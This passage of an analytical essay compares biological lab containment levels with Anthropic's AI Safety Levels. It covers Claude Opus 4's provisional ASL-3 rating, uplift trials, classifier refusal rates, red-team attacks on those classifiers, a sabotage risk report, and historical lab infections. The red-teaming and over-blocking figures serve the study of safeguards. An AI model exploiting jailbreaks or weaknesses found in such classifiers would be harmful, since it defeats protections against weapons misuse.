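- whether it causes milder disease in animals;
- what happens when researchers inject large doses into the brain, for viruses that affect the nervous system;
- whether it can revert to a dangerous form.

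Researchers should use the strictest containment that any of the parent viruses requires when they verify that the virus is weaker. This avoids the circularity in code IE because the cabinets and filters protect the staff but the infected animals still receive a full dose, so the tests show what the virus can do.

### What became of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced a similar difficulty after it released Claude Opus 4. The public version ran behind classifiers, so a year without a known disaster would tell us little about what people could have done without them. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might return to ASL-2 protections if further evaluation showed they were enough, but it does not appear to have done so.

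Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. The biological evaluations in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* consist of tests to rule out ASL-4, the next level, and some additional automated tests for ASL-3. In October, the company completed its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4, with an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2025) determined that the model did not cross the ASL-4 threshold for automating AI research. This finding did not settle whether the model needed ASL-3 because of biological weapons.

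The best evidence of Claude Opus 4's later status is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which identifies Claude Sonnet 4 as the company's most capable model under ASL-2. Opus 4 was more capable, so it must still have been under ASL-3, although the report's table of current levels omits it. Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4" and its successors.

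According to *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation software company Make, Anthropic scheduled Claude Opus 4 to leave its developer service on that date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the same retirement date for Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4 therefore seems to have kept its provisional level until it was retired, nearly 13 months after its release, without Anthropic determining whether it needed ASL-3.

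Anthropic explained that since launching Claude Opus 4 it had required ASL-3 for any model with "similar or greater general capabilities", which it determined by comparing scores on automated tests. This gives the company a fixed reference in biology, but how dangerous Claude Opus 4 itself is remains uncertain. If ASL-3 was more than Claude Opus 4 needed, later models of similar ability could also be placed at a higher level than they need.

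A new model can still receive the lower level. Anthropic placed Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model released after Opus 4, under ASL-2. It scored 0.76 on the first virology task, close to the 0.8 mark for ASL-3, so Anthropic evidently did not treat one high score as decisive.

The safeguards under ASL-3 also changed somewhat. Anthropic relied less on reviewing conversations afterwards because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. From November 2025, it exempted individual employees of large organisations from its classifiers instead of exempting whole organisations. These changes came from experience with the safeguards and assessments of who needed access, not from new evidence about the model's abilities.

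The safeguards also did not cover all use of the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The biological classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026.

### Why ruling out danger gets harder near a threshold

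In May 2025 Anthropic warned that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. One reason is that quick rule-out tests stop being useful once models have the skills those tests check for. The developer then has to measure how much the models help people, which requires volunteers, graders and time.

The number of volunteers needed also rises steeply as scores approach the limit. In Anthropic's uplift trial, the acceptable limit of 2.8-fold uplift corresponded to an average score of 70 per cent. The Sonnet 4 group scored 28 points below that, and the Opus 4 group only 7. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so establishing a 7-point gap as clearly as a 28-point gap takes about 16 times as many people. Groups of 8 to 10 would have to grow to about 130 to 160, even if the control group's average were known exactly.

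A larger trial would still rely on proxies and leave other questions open. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how skilled the attackers would be, and that experts disagree about the importance of *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill needed to apply theory.

A low score can also result from a poor test. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as taking the best of several attempts, and that it could not confidently predict how much a model would improve before the next round of tests. These problems matter little if a model is far below the threshold, but they can change the conclusion if it is close.

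Anthropic now runs fewer of the most informative tests on its strongest models. Anthropic says it reserves uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the result can determine whether a model needs ASL-2 or ASL-3, and gives its strongest models ASL-3 without one. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it therefore reported the uplift result for Claude Opus 4, a model nine months older. This saves money and keeps the stricter protections in place, but it leaves Anthropic without the evidence that could lower the level for those models.

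A similar problem arose with Anthropic's threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis of risks and safeguards, so Anthropic could do much of that work before deciding whether a model had crossed it.

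### An earlier reading of the evidence

In 2024, before any developer had taken these precautions, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published research and concluded that current AI models did not pose an immediate biological risk. They examined four studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack:

| Study | Participants | Comparison with internet access | Result |
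|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND Corporation, 2024 | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 (Claude 3) | Not stated | Yes | Minor uplift, with unclear significance |

They also argued that getting information is only an early step. An attacker must still obtain materials, make the agent in a laboratory and release it, and no study had connected a chatbot's help with planning to success at those later steps. They called for research that covers all of these steps, with proper control groups and realistic tasks.

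Peppin and colleagues and Anthropic mainly disagree about what to assume while evidence is missing. Because no effect has been demonstrated, the review does not regard current models as an immediate risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a developer to apply the stricter safeguards unless it could show that a model was safe. Small studies cannot settle this disagreement, because a statistically insignificant result may only mean that the study had too few participants to detect an effect.

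The review's conclusion about planning now looks dated. The review acknowledged that more capable models might change that conclusion, and in Anthropic's 2025 trial, people with Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. The evidence still depends heavily on one contractor. Gryphon Scientific took part in the RAND, OpenAI and Claude 3 studies, and Deloitte, which bought Gryphon in April 2024, graded Anthropic's 2025 trial.

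### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

A later trial directly tested the review's other point, that good plans may not lead to success in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports this trial of 153 novices, which Chan and colleagues summarised. The participants were people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a BSL-2 laboratory.

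The work modelled *reverse genetics*, making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce adeno-associated virus (which does not cause disease in people) and measure RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

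The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all without safety classifiers. The trial therefore included Claude Opus 4 without the main protection that ASL-3 adds. A decision to return the model to ASL-2 would need to consider how it behaves without that protection.

The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. In this table, the P-value is the probability of a gain at least as large as the one observed if AI made no difference:

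| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants with at least 90% attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Only nine people completed the three tasks, so the main comparison provides very little evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8 per cent with the internet and 40.4 per cent with AI. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting even a threefold increase in the odds of success.

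The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also progressed further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

The participants' records suggest why the benefit was small. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for DNA assembly. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Heavy users of AI did no better at cell culture than light users.

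Mid-2025 models probably gave the average novice modest help with laboratory work, and a very large effect on a typical task was unlikely. This supports the view that Anthropic's text-based trial overstated how much Claude Opus 4 would help an attacker in practice, but it does not establish that ASL-2 would have been enough. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, while Anthropic's threshold gives an attacker up to a year. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants could switch between models, so the results do not isolate the effect of Claude Opus 4.

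The upper limit of 2.62 is not directly comparable with Anthropic's acceptable uplift of 2.8, because the first is a ratio of success rates at a laboratory task and the second is a ratio of scores for written plans. Both are averages, whereas a developer also has to worry about the most capable people who might misuse its model. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

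The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools have since reduced errors in sequence analysis and protocols, the kind of work in which the models' help had been inadequate. They also expect novices to get better at using AI, and warn against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

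By the time the trial came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with novices for a 2026 model.

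## What it costs to set the level too high

Hong and colleagues gave their novices eight weeks in a BSL-2 laboratory. At BSL-4, that would not have been long enough for any of them to be admitted. Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012) report in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* that medical and behavioural screening of new staff at US laboratories then took one to two months or longer. Anyone who wanted to work with *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins that US law restricts because of their possible use as weapons, also needed a federal background check, which took 3 to 24 months.

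Recruits then learned the theory of biosafety and how the building worked. Some institutions added a three-week course or required earlier experience at BSL-3. After that, a mentor supervised each recruit through many entries and exits until a committee and the laboratory director agreed that the recruit could work alone.

Part of this delay comes from the clearance that US security law requires for work with restricted viruses. A newly discovered virus may not be on the restricted list, but BSL-4 laboratories also hold Ebola and other viruses that are, so researchers who study the new virus there probably still need clearance.

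### Working in a suit

In 2012 it took at least 15 minutes to enter a BSL-4 laboratory and about 20 to leave. On the way in, staff changed all their clothes, checked their pressurised suits for tears and passed through a sealed chamber. On the way out, they scrubbed their suits in a chemical shower and then took an ordinary shower. They also had to replace the outer gloves at least once a week, which took another 15 to 30 minutes because they then had to test the suit for leaks.

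An air hose keeps the suit inflated, and the wearer has to unplug and reconnect it to cross the room. The suit is so noisy that staff wear earplugs and sometimes communicate by writing or mime. They wear thick gloves over thin ones, which makes it hard to cap hundreds of small tubes, and the face shield keeps their eyes away from the microscope. Some institutions limit the time anyone spends inside, because tired people make mistakes. The protection justifies these handicaps when staff work with Ebola virus, but with a mild virus they are clumsier and more tired for no benefit.

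Samples can take longer to leave the laboratory than people do. Some chemicals used to extract genetic material inactivate a virus at once, so those samples can leave the same day, but tissue usually has to sit in formalin for at least 21 days. To approve a new method, a laboratory must show that no live virus survives it. Staff try to grow virus from the treated sample in two successive cell cultures, each lasting four to seven days or more, and then look for traces of it. Shurtleff and colleagues estimate that this takes up to a month and call for three repetitions. A laboratory that uses radiation has to establish the right dose for each virus, so it has no established dose for a new one.

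BSL-4 lab space is also scarce. Trials of vaccines and drugs for regulatory approval often share rooms with basic research and take priority over it. Finding out whether an unfamiliar virus is dangerous is basic research, so it is likely to wait. A needless BSL-4 rating can therefore delay the research that would lower it, and that research then takes up space needed for work on more dangerous viruses.

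### Building and running the laboratories

*Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites an industry estimate that maintaining a high-containment laboratory for a year costs 10 to 15 per cent of the price of building it. At that rate, maintenance costs as much as construction every seven to ten years. Kazakhstan's Central Reference Laboratory, a BSL-3 facility commissioned in 2017, cost $102 million and needs an estimated $10 million to $15 million a year.

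A single-purpose laboratory can cost much less. *Feasibility of establishing a biosafety level 3 tuberculosis culture laboratory* describes one in Uganda that cost about $130,000 to build in 2009. Equipment and glassware added about $265,000 and the first year's supplies about $135,000, for a total of roughly $530,000. The studies that funded it ended in 2011, and the laboratory came to depend on fees from other research projects.

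Many countries have few high-containment laboratories. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, 47.1 per cent of them in the United States. The other countries average about 13 each. China has only a few dozen with national accreditation, according to *The study of biosafety risk identification and analysis for facilities*, which attributes their high cost to imported equipment. BSL-4 space is even scarcer. In 2013 the European Union's eight BSL-4 laboratories had about 1,800 square metres of containment space in total, according to *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe*.

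Delays to research on a new pathogen are hard to document because nobody records experiments that never began. Delays are easier to see in the diagnosis of known diseases. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, even provincial hospitals had no BSL-3 laboratory for handling suspect specimens safely. *Recurrent Ebolavirus disease in the Democratic Republic of Congo* reports that the first affected areas waited several months for laboratory capacity. Decades of conflict and mismanagement had also wrecked the country's hospitals, so the containment requirement was only one cause of the delay.

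CDC avoided this problem with SARS-CoV-2, then a new virus, by allowing routine testing at BSL-2. If it had required BSL-3 for every swab, American hospitals would have had to send their specimens to a limited number of specialised laboratories, and many other countries would have had almost nowhere to send theirs. Only researchers who grew the virus had to work at BSL-3.

### Patients who waited for an Ebola result

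In hospitals, the cost of excessive caution can fall on the patient whose specimen frightens the staff. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, CDC advised American doctors and health departments on patients who might have the disease. Karwowski, Meites and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical Inquiries Regarding Ebola Virus Disease Received by CDC*, reviewed the calls from 9 July to 15 November:

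| Group | People | Share who had Ebola |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone a doctor or health department asked about | 650 | 0.6% |
| People with both symptoms and a known risk of exposure | 118 | 3.4% |
| People tested for Ebola virus | 61 | 6.6% |
| People with confirmed Ebola | 4 | 100% |

Three quarters of the 650 people had neither visited an affected country nor had contact with an Ebola patient. Some of the others had illnesses that needed prompt treatment. Doctors reported another diagnosis for 13 of 33 recent travellers who tested negative for Ebola, most often malaria, with five cases.

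Fear of infection delayed care for several patients. Some hospitals put off blood counts, liver tests and malaria tests until they had a negative Ebola result. Others delayed scans or the assessment of non-infectious conditions, such as severe high blood pressure. Delaying malaria tests was particularly risky because malaria causes a similar fever, was the most likely alternative diagnosis in these travellers, and can kill within days if untreated.

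At least two people who tested negative for Ebola died of other causes. Karwowski and colleagues do not say that delay contributed to either death. They worked from call logs that did not record clinical details systematically. Their evidence shows that delays happened, but not how often they happened or how much harm they did.

Not all the caution was excessive. Two of the four confirmed patients were health workers who had given intensive care to the first person diagnosed in the United States. CDC wanted hospitals to prepare so that they could run other tests while still protecting staff, and it advised that considering Ebola should not delay care for likelier illnesses. Asking about travel and contacts would have spared many patients any special handling. All four people with Ebola had a risk factor that a careful history could reveal. Ten people without one were tested anyway at the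 request of a health department, and all ten were negative.

### What Anthropic's classifiers block

With AI models, the most visible drawback of setting the level too high is refused requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report inviting 405 people to attack a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers and paying them $95,000 in rewards. The prototype held up well, but it would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for use in a product.

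The team then gave the classifiers many more examples of harmless use and reset the scores at which they intervene. Refusals fell steeply and have continued to fall:

| Version | Traffic refused | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% | Traffic on Anthropic's chat service |
| Improved version, same weapons covered | About 1.74% | Traffic on Anthropic's chat service |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 5,000 random conversations |
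| Claude Opus 4 in production | Roughly 0.08% | Inferred from a later statement by Anthropic |
| Previous generation, measured again | 0.073% | Production traffic |
| Version of January 2026 | 0.050% | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

Anthropic did not publish a false-positive rate when it released Claude Opus 4. It wrote only that false positives were inevitable and would affect a narrow range of traffic. The estimate in the table comes from a statement that CyberScoop quoted at the launch of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic claimed to have cut false positives tenfold since it first described them and twofold since releasing Opus 4. If the rate started at 0.38 per cent, it was about 0.08 per cent for Opus 4.

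The latest figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports a December 2025 trial of the new system on real traffic. The trial was a *shadow deployment*, in which a system's verdicts normally do not reach users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the result as an 87 per cent drop in refusals of harmless queries, which makes it look better than it was in one respect and worse in another.

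The 87 per cent drop overstates the improvement because it compares the new refusal rate with the old figure of 0.38 points, which came from a much smaller sample. In that sample of 5,000 conversations, 0.38 points is 19 conversations, and Anthropic acknowledged that the increase was not statistically significant. The new system's refusal rate on production traffic was about a third lower than the previous generation's 0.073 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues count every refused query, including any that deserved refusal, so wrongly refused queries made up at most 0.05 per cent of the traffic.

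Computing costs fell much further than refusals did. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their chemical-weapons classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, based on the cost of processing a random sample of traffic and assuming an efficient implementation. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it described the added cost only as "moderate". The new system would add about 1 per cent if applied to Opus 4's traffic.

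Most of that saving comes from checking in two stages. A *probe*, a simple classifier, reads the internal signals that the model already produces as it writes an answer. It takes almost no extra computing and passes only about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a more capable classifier. The percentages for the old and new systems are not strictly comparable, because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more computing. Compared directly, the new system needs 3.5 per cent of the computing that the previous one did.

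These savings do not seem to have weakened the protection. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous generation in 695,000 attempts, and one in the new system in 198,000 attempts. However, one weakness is too few for a precise comparison, and Anthropic ran the tests itself.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it warned in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its production system might be less robust than the one attackers had tested in an earlier public challenge, because the production classifiers were smaller and the company was aiming for fewer false positives.

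BSL-4 offers less room for savings of this kind. Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers by a factor of roughly 28, but a chemical shower takes several minutes each time, and engineers cannot shorten it by that much.

### Biologists and security researchers

Most users never ask about viruses, so the average false-positive rate over all traffic is a poor guide to the rate for the people most likely to be blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. For biology, Anthropic reported that its classifiers wrongly flagged 17.9 per cent of the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 21.5 per cent after the company retrained them to resist new jailbreaks. These results come from a retraining experiment, so they do not show how often the production system blocked biologists, but they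 do show that a classifier can go almost unnoticed by most users and still block a specialist every few questions.

Anthropic's plan for responding quickly to new jailbreaks depends on retraining its classifiers, but in one experiment retraining made them more likely to flag general biology. The company thought it could largely correct this by adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data.

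The classifiers that Anthropic prepared for release blocked the question or the model's answer in 72.3 per cent of cases on VCT, the virology exam. The company presented this as evidence that the classifiers covered a broad range of harmful queries, though it noted that the exam leaves out some clearly hazardous information. But a virologist with an ordinary laboratory problem may well ask similar questions, and would often get no help from the model.

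Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* explains that the filters look for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that they sometimes flag normal content. When Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5, users could continue an interrupted conversation with Sonnet 4, which was under the lower ASL-2 standard. This was a sensible way to limit the harm of wrongly blocking someone, since the user could still finish the task with some loss of quality. It works well only while the company still offers a capable model at the lower level, and Anthropic has since scheduled Sonnet 4 for retirement.

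People who need the stronger model for dual-use work can ask Anthropic for an exemption. The company at first offered exemptions only to organisations it already had a relationship with, so a large drug company would have found it easier to qualify than a doctoral student or a small laboratory with no contract. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI instead checks the identity of individual heavy users.

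Exemptions can also both weaken and strengthen safety. An attacker could pose as a trusted customer or steal one's access key, so Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys. But Anthropic argues that blocking narrowly and letting people apply for exemptions gives them less reason to look for jailbreaks. A biologist who can apply for access has less need to defeat the classifiers, and so is less likely to publish a method that an attacker could use.

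Researchers who study the models themselves may also need exemptions. Hong and colleagues tested models without safety classifiers. With the classifiers running, a poor result could have meant either that the model lacked knowledge or that the classifiers had withheld it. A developer that gives no outsider unfiltered access makes it harder to gather evidence that the safeguards are unnecessary, much as the BSL-3 rule does for viruses that laboratories have too little experience with.

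### Whether frequent precautions lose their value

One argument against frequent precaution is that people learn less from a warning they hear often. For example, CDC received an average of 10 Ebola inquiries a week until it confirmed the first American case on 30 September 2014. By mid-October it was receiving 227 a week, and most of the increase concerned people with no known exposure. Each call was now much weaker evidence that a patient might have Ebola, but it still took up an expert's time.

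AI safety levels have become less informative in a similar way. In May 2025, the public could infer from Claude Opus 4's ASL-3 label that the model had done worryingly well on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic later required ASL-3 for every model of similar or greater general ability. A customer can now learn little from the label on a new flagship model except that it is at least about as capable as Opus 4, which the customer probably knew. If one of these models proved much more dangerous than the others, the ASL-3 label alone would not distinguish it.

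False alarms matter less for the safeguards than for the public's understanding of them. Hospital staff who have seen many false alarms may take the next one less seriously, but a classifier checks every conversation the same way. Anthropic can also publish its test results alongside the level, which gives readers more information than the label does. False alarms matter most where people have to act on the warning themselves.

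A second argument is that setting the level too high can delay useful research. If a drug or vaccine arrives late because its developers had to work at BSL-4, or because a model would not answer their questions, people may die, and nobody will trace those deaths to a safety level. The size of this loss is unknown in both fields. Laboratories can at least count the months that a clearance takes. AI companies can count refused requests, but a refusal rate does not show whether the user rephrased the question and continued, switched to another company's model or abandoned the project.

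Anthropic's case for acting anyway depends on keeping the safeguards narrow and reversible. It interpreted its policy as ruling out "extraordinarily restrictive measures" whose burden was out of proportion to their benefits. The measurements support much of this case. For most users, one refusal in every 2,000 queries and about 1 per cent more computing is a small burden, even if the danger turns out to be slight.

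The case for the precaution weakens over time. Anthropic never reversed it for Opus 4, and the classifiers, at first limited to biological weapons, also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones by the time of Sonnet 4.5. If a safeguard is cheap to keep, its developer has little reason to pay for the trials that could remove it, so it may go on burdening the people it blocks long after the developer has stopped noticing.

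## What it costs to set the level too low

Taking too few precautions in a laboratory can make people ill, whereas a classifier that wrongly blocks a biologist does not. The first sign of the mistake is often a sick staff member, and some of the worst infections have come from agents nobody had yet identified.

### Marburg, 1967

In August 1967, workers in Marburg and Frankfurt in West Germany and in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, began to fall ill with a fever that doctors did not recognise. All three sites had received African green monkeys from Uganda, and staff cut them open to collect kidney cells for growing vaccine strains of poliovirus. *Forty-Five Years of Marburg Virus Research* reports 25 people in the first wave and six more who caught the disease later. Seven of the 31 died.

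These workers treated the monkeys as raw material, not as suspicious specimens, so nobody had a reason to ask what precautions the organs needed. Even the rule that SALS later wrote for unidentified viruses would not have covered them, because it applies to people who set out to isolate a virus.

According to *Marburg virus disease* (1973), symptoms began four to seven days after infection, and the virus was present in patients' blood, urine, throat washings and semen. Scientists in Marburg and Hamburg identified the virus in less than three months. Before they did, a paper in *The Lancet* wrongly attributed the disease to rickettsia or chlamydia, which are bacteria. Anyone who relied on that paper would have prepared for an infection that antibiotics can treat.

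The early cases also gave too mild a picture of the virus. About 23 per cent of the 1967 patients died, but Henry and Murphy (2017), in *Etymologia*, give death rates of 83 per cent for an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998 and 90 per cent for one in Angola in 2004. Better hospital care in Europe may explain part of the gap. Even so, a committee that had rated the virus on its first 31 patients would have underestimated how deadly it could be.

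After the Marburg outbreak, scientists wanted the best containment available, but there was little to be had. CDC borrowed a mobile laboratory from NIH and set it up in its own car park. Henry and Murphy estimated its protection at roughly BSL-2 with some additions, well below the BSL-4 that laboratories use for the virus today. The Belgrade infections received less attention than the German ones. *A Forgotten Episode of Marburg Virus Disease* (Ristanović, Kokoškov and colleagues, 2020) re-examined them half a century later.

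### Lassa virus at Yale, 1969

The Yale Arbovirus Research Unit routinely handled unidentified viruses. *Exploiting the Legacy of the Arbovirus Hunters* describes how, after the Rockefeller Foundation moved its virus group to Yale in 1964, the unit received samples from around the world to identify. In 1969 two people there caught Lassa virus, which was new to science, and one of them died.

In the 1976 survey by the Subcommittee on Arbovirus Laboratory Safety, the unit described its facility as type C. Type C laboratories restricted access, trained their staff for dangerous agents and kept the air pressure low where people handled viruses, so that air flowed inwards, but they did not have to do all the work in safety cabinets. The unit had 45 people at risk and reported that it did not know how either person had caught Lassa virus.

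The unit's entries in the survey add up to 13 illnesses from laboratory infections between 1964 and 1975, including the Lassa cases and others of dengue, chikungunya and Omsk hemorrhagic fever. The unit could identify the source of only one, an accident with Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus. The survey mentions a death only for Lassa. Lassa virus may have escaped containment for the same reason as the others, and the unit could not have known beforehand that it would be the lethal one.

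Under the 1978 recommendations, an unidentified virus would have started at level 3B, which called for safety cabinets, a full change of clothes and filtered exhaust air. A type C facility such as Yale's did not need any of these.

Published reports can miss even serious cases. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a review of the evidence behind laboratory practices, found only one published laboratory-acquired case of Lassa fever from an American research institute, but the survey lists two from Yale alone.

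### Cultures that nobody suspected

Hospital laboratories still make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale when they grow a dangerous bacterium on an open bench because no one suspected it. *Brucella* is the usual example.

*Laboratory Exposures to Brucellae and Implications for Bioterrorism* describes a laboratory that mistook a culture from a patient's chest wall for a different bacterium. It recognised the culture as *Brucella melitensis* only 22 days after the specimen was collected. By then, 26 workers had potentially been exposed, six of whom had handled the bacterium directly. Doctors offered these six a three-week course of antibiotics. The five who accepted stayed well, and the one who refused developed brucellosis. Nineteen other workers showed no sign of infection. Six people are too few to prove that the drugs work, and nobody has run a controlled trial, but the case suggests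 that a laboratory can sometimes limit the harm weeks after its mistake.

*Laboratory-acquired Brucellosis* describes a case in New York in which a laboratory misidentified *Brucella* in a patient's blood and processed the culture on an open bench. A laboratory worker fell ill about five weeks later. A second worker then tested the first worker's blood, also on an open bench, and became infected. Investigators found the bacterium's DNA in material from the original Gram stain, which linked the first worker to the patient. They suspected the catalase test in particular, because *Brucella* makes the test liquid bubble and bursting bubbles can throw bacteria into the air. The Toronto hospital laboratory uses the same test to check for *Brucella*, but its staff move the culture into a cabinet first.

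*Laboratory Exposures from an Unsuspected Case of Human Infection with Brucella canis* reports that 17 people had high-risk exposures. Nine had worked on the culture on an open bench, and eight had been within five feet of it. One of the 17 had antibodies three months later, despite starting antibiotics 12 days after the exposure. No one reported symptoms in six months of follow-up.

The laboratory responded by adding a warning sign that does not depend on the doctor or the microscope. *Brucella* usually takes more than 48 hours to show up in an automated blood culture, because the bacteria divide slowly and patients have few of them in their blood. When an aerobic bottle turns positive after 48 hours, staff now open it in a safety cabinet, wearing a respirator and face shield, and label its plates as possible Risk Group 3. Some harmless slow-growing bacteria will also trigger the rule, but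 handling them in the cabinet adds little work.

Safety cabinets protect only the people who use them. *Hospital-Associated Transmission of Brucella melitensis outside the Laboratory* describes a case at another Toronto hospital, where the microbiology laboratory first processes every specimen in a cabinet, whatever the doctor suspects. In 2012 the laboratory received hip fluid from a patient who had drunk unpasteurised buffalo milk in India, but the request did not mention *Brucella*. The reported transmission happened outside the laboratory, where the staff who drew the fluid had worn gloves but no masks.

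### Exposures that usually do no harm

Unsuspected cultures of *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the soil bacterium that causes melioidosis, have had very different consequences. American laboratories expect it so rarely that they often handle it on the open bench before they identify it. *Occupational Laboratory Exposures to Burkholderia pseudomallei in the United States* (Richardson, Elrod and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 160 exposure events reported from 2008 to 2024.

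From 2008 to 2014, CDC learned of 81 times a laboratory received a sample that turned out to contain the bacterium. At least 48 of these events led to exposures, affecting 288 people. The most common low-risk activity was lifting the lid of a culture plate outside a biosafety cabinet. All the high-risk activities also took place outside a cabinet, and nearly all risked spraying bacteria into the air. Four laboratories accounted for a third of the events, so some repeated the mistake.

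CDC tested the blood of 855 exposed people, and 105 of them (12 per cent) had antibodies. None is known to have developed melioidosis. When no illnesses are recorded, the highest plausible risk is roughly 3 divided by the number of people exposed, which here is 3 ÷ 855, or about 0.35 per cent per person. But CDC had no information about the health of 499 of these people. Counting only the 356 who were checked for symptoms raises the limit to about 0.8 per cent.

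The 12 per cent figure probably overstates how many people these events infected. Only five people showed the fourfold rise in antibodies that suggests a recent infection. Everyone who went from negative to positive later returned to negative, so the 91 people who stayed positive must already have been positive in their first sample. Some may have been exposed to the bacterium earlier, possibly in the same job. Some results may also be false positives, although none of 90 healthy American blood donors had tested positive.

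According to *Treatment and prophylaxis of melioidosis*, only two laboratory infections with the bacterium that causes the disease are well described, and both followed major lapses in technique. No infection is known to have come from identifying the bacterium or testing it against antibiotics. Handling an ordinary specimen containing this Risk Group 3 agent at BSL-2 therefore appears much less dangerous than the agent's classification suggests.

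That record comes from the United States, which has only about 12 reported cases a year, most of them in travellers. This makes travel history a useful warning sign, but it may become less useful. *Burkholderia pseudomallei Laboratory Exposure, Arizona, USA* (Speiser, Graf and colleagues, 2023) reports that CDC has found the bacterium in the environment on the Gulf Coast of Mississippi. A patient who has never left the country could now bring it into a laboratory whose staff would not suspect it.

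### Infection rates by type of facility

Individual cases show that people fall ill when a laboratory's precautions are too weak. Measuring how much stricter containment reduces the risk requires knowing how many infections occurred and how much laboratory work was done. The SALS survey has both figures for Venezuelan equine encephalitis (VEE) virus, which mosquitoes spread among horses and people in the Americas.

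Type B laboratories almost certainly reported 23 illnesses, not the 93 given in the digitised copy of the survey's summary table. The survey's own list of cases has seven type B laboratories, with 3, 3, 3, 5, 1, 3 and 5 illnesses, which add up to 23, and it agrees with the table for the other types. Six of the seven stated how many people were at risk, 80 in all, which is fewer than 93. CDC's later count of 150 laboratory cases of VEE, only 32 more than the 118 known by 1967, also fits 23 better.

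Dividing the illnesses by the experience number, the survey's rough measure of people at risk and how often they handled the virus, gives these rates:

| Facility | Main protection | Illnesses | Experience | Illnesses per 100 units | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | No rigorous containment | 1 | 162 | 0.6 | 0.02 to 3.4 |
| Type B | Trained staff, restricted access, vaccination where possible | 23 | 876 | 2.6 | 1.7 to 3.9 |
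| Type C | As type B, with low air pressure where staff handle the virus | 6 | 1,026 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Type D | As type C, with all work in safety cabinets in an isolated area | 0 | 1,828 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |

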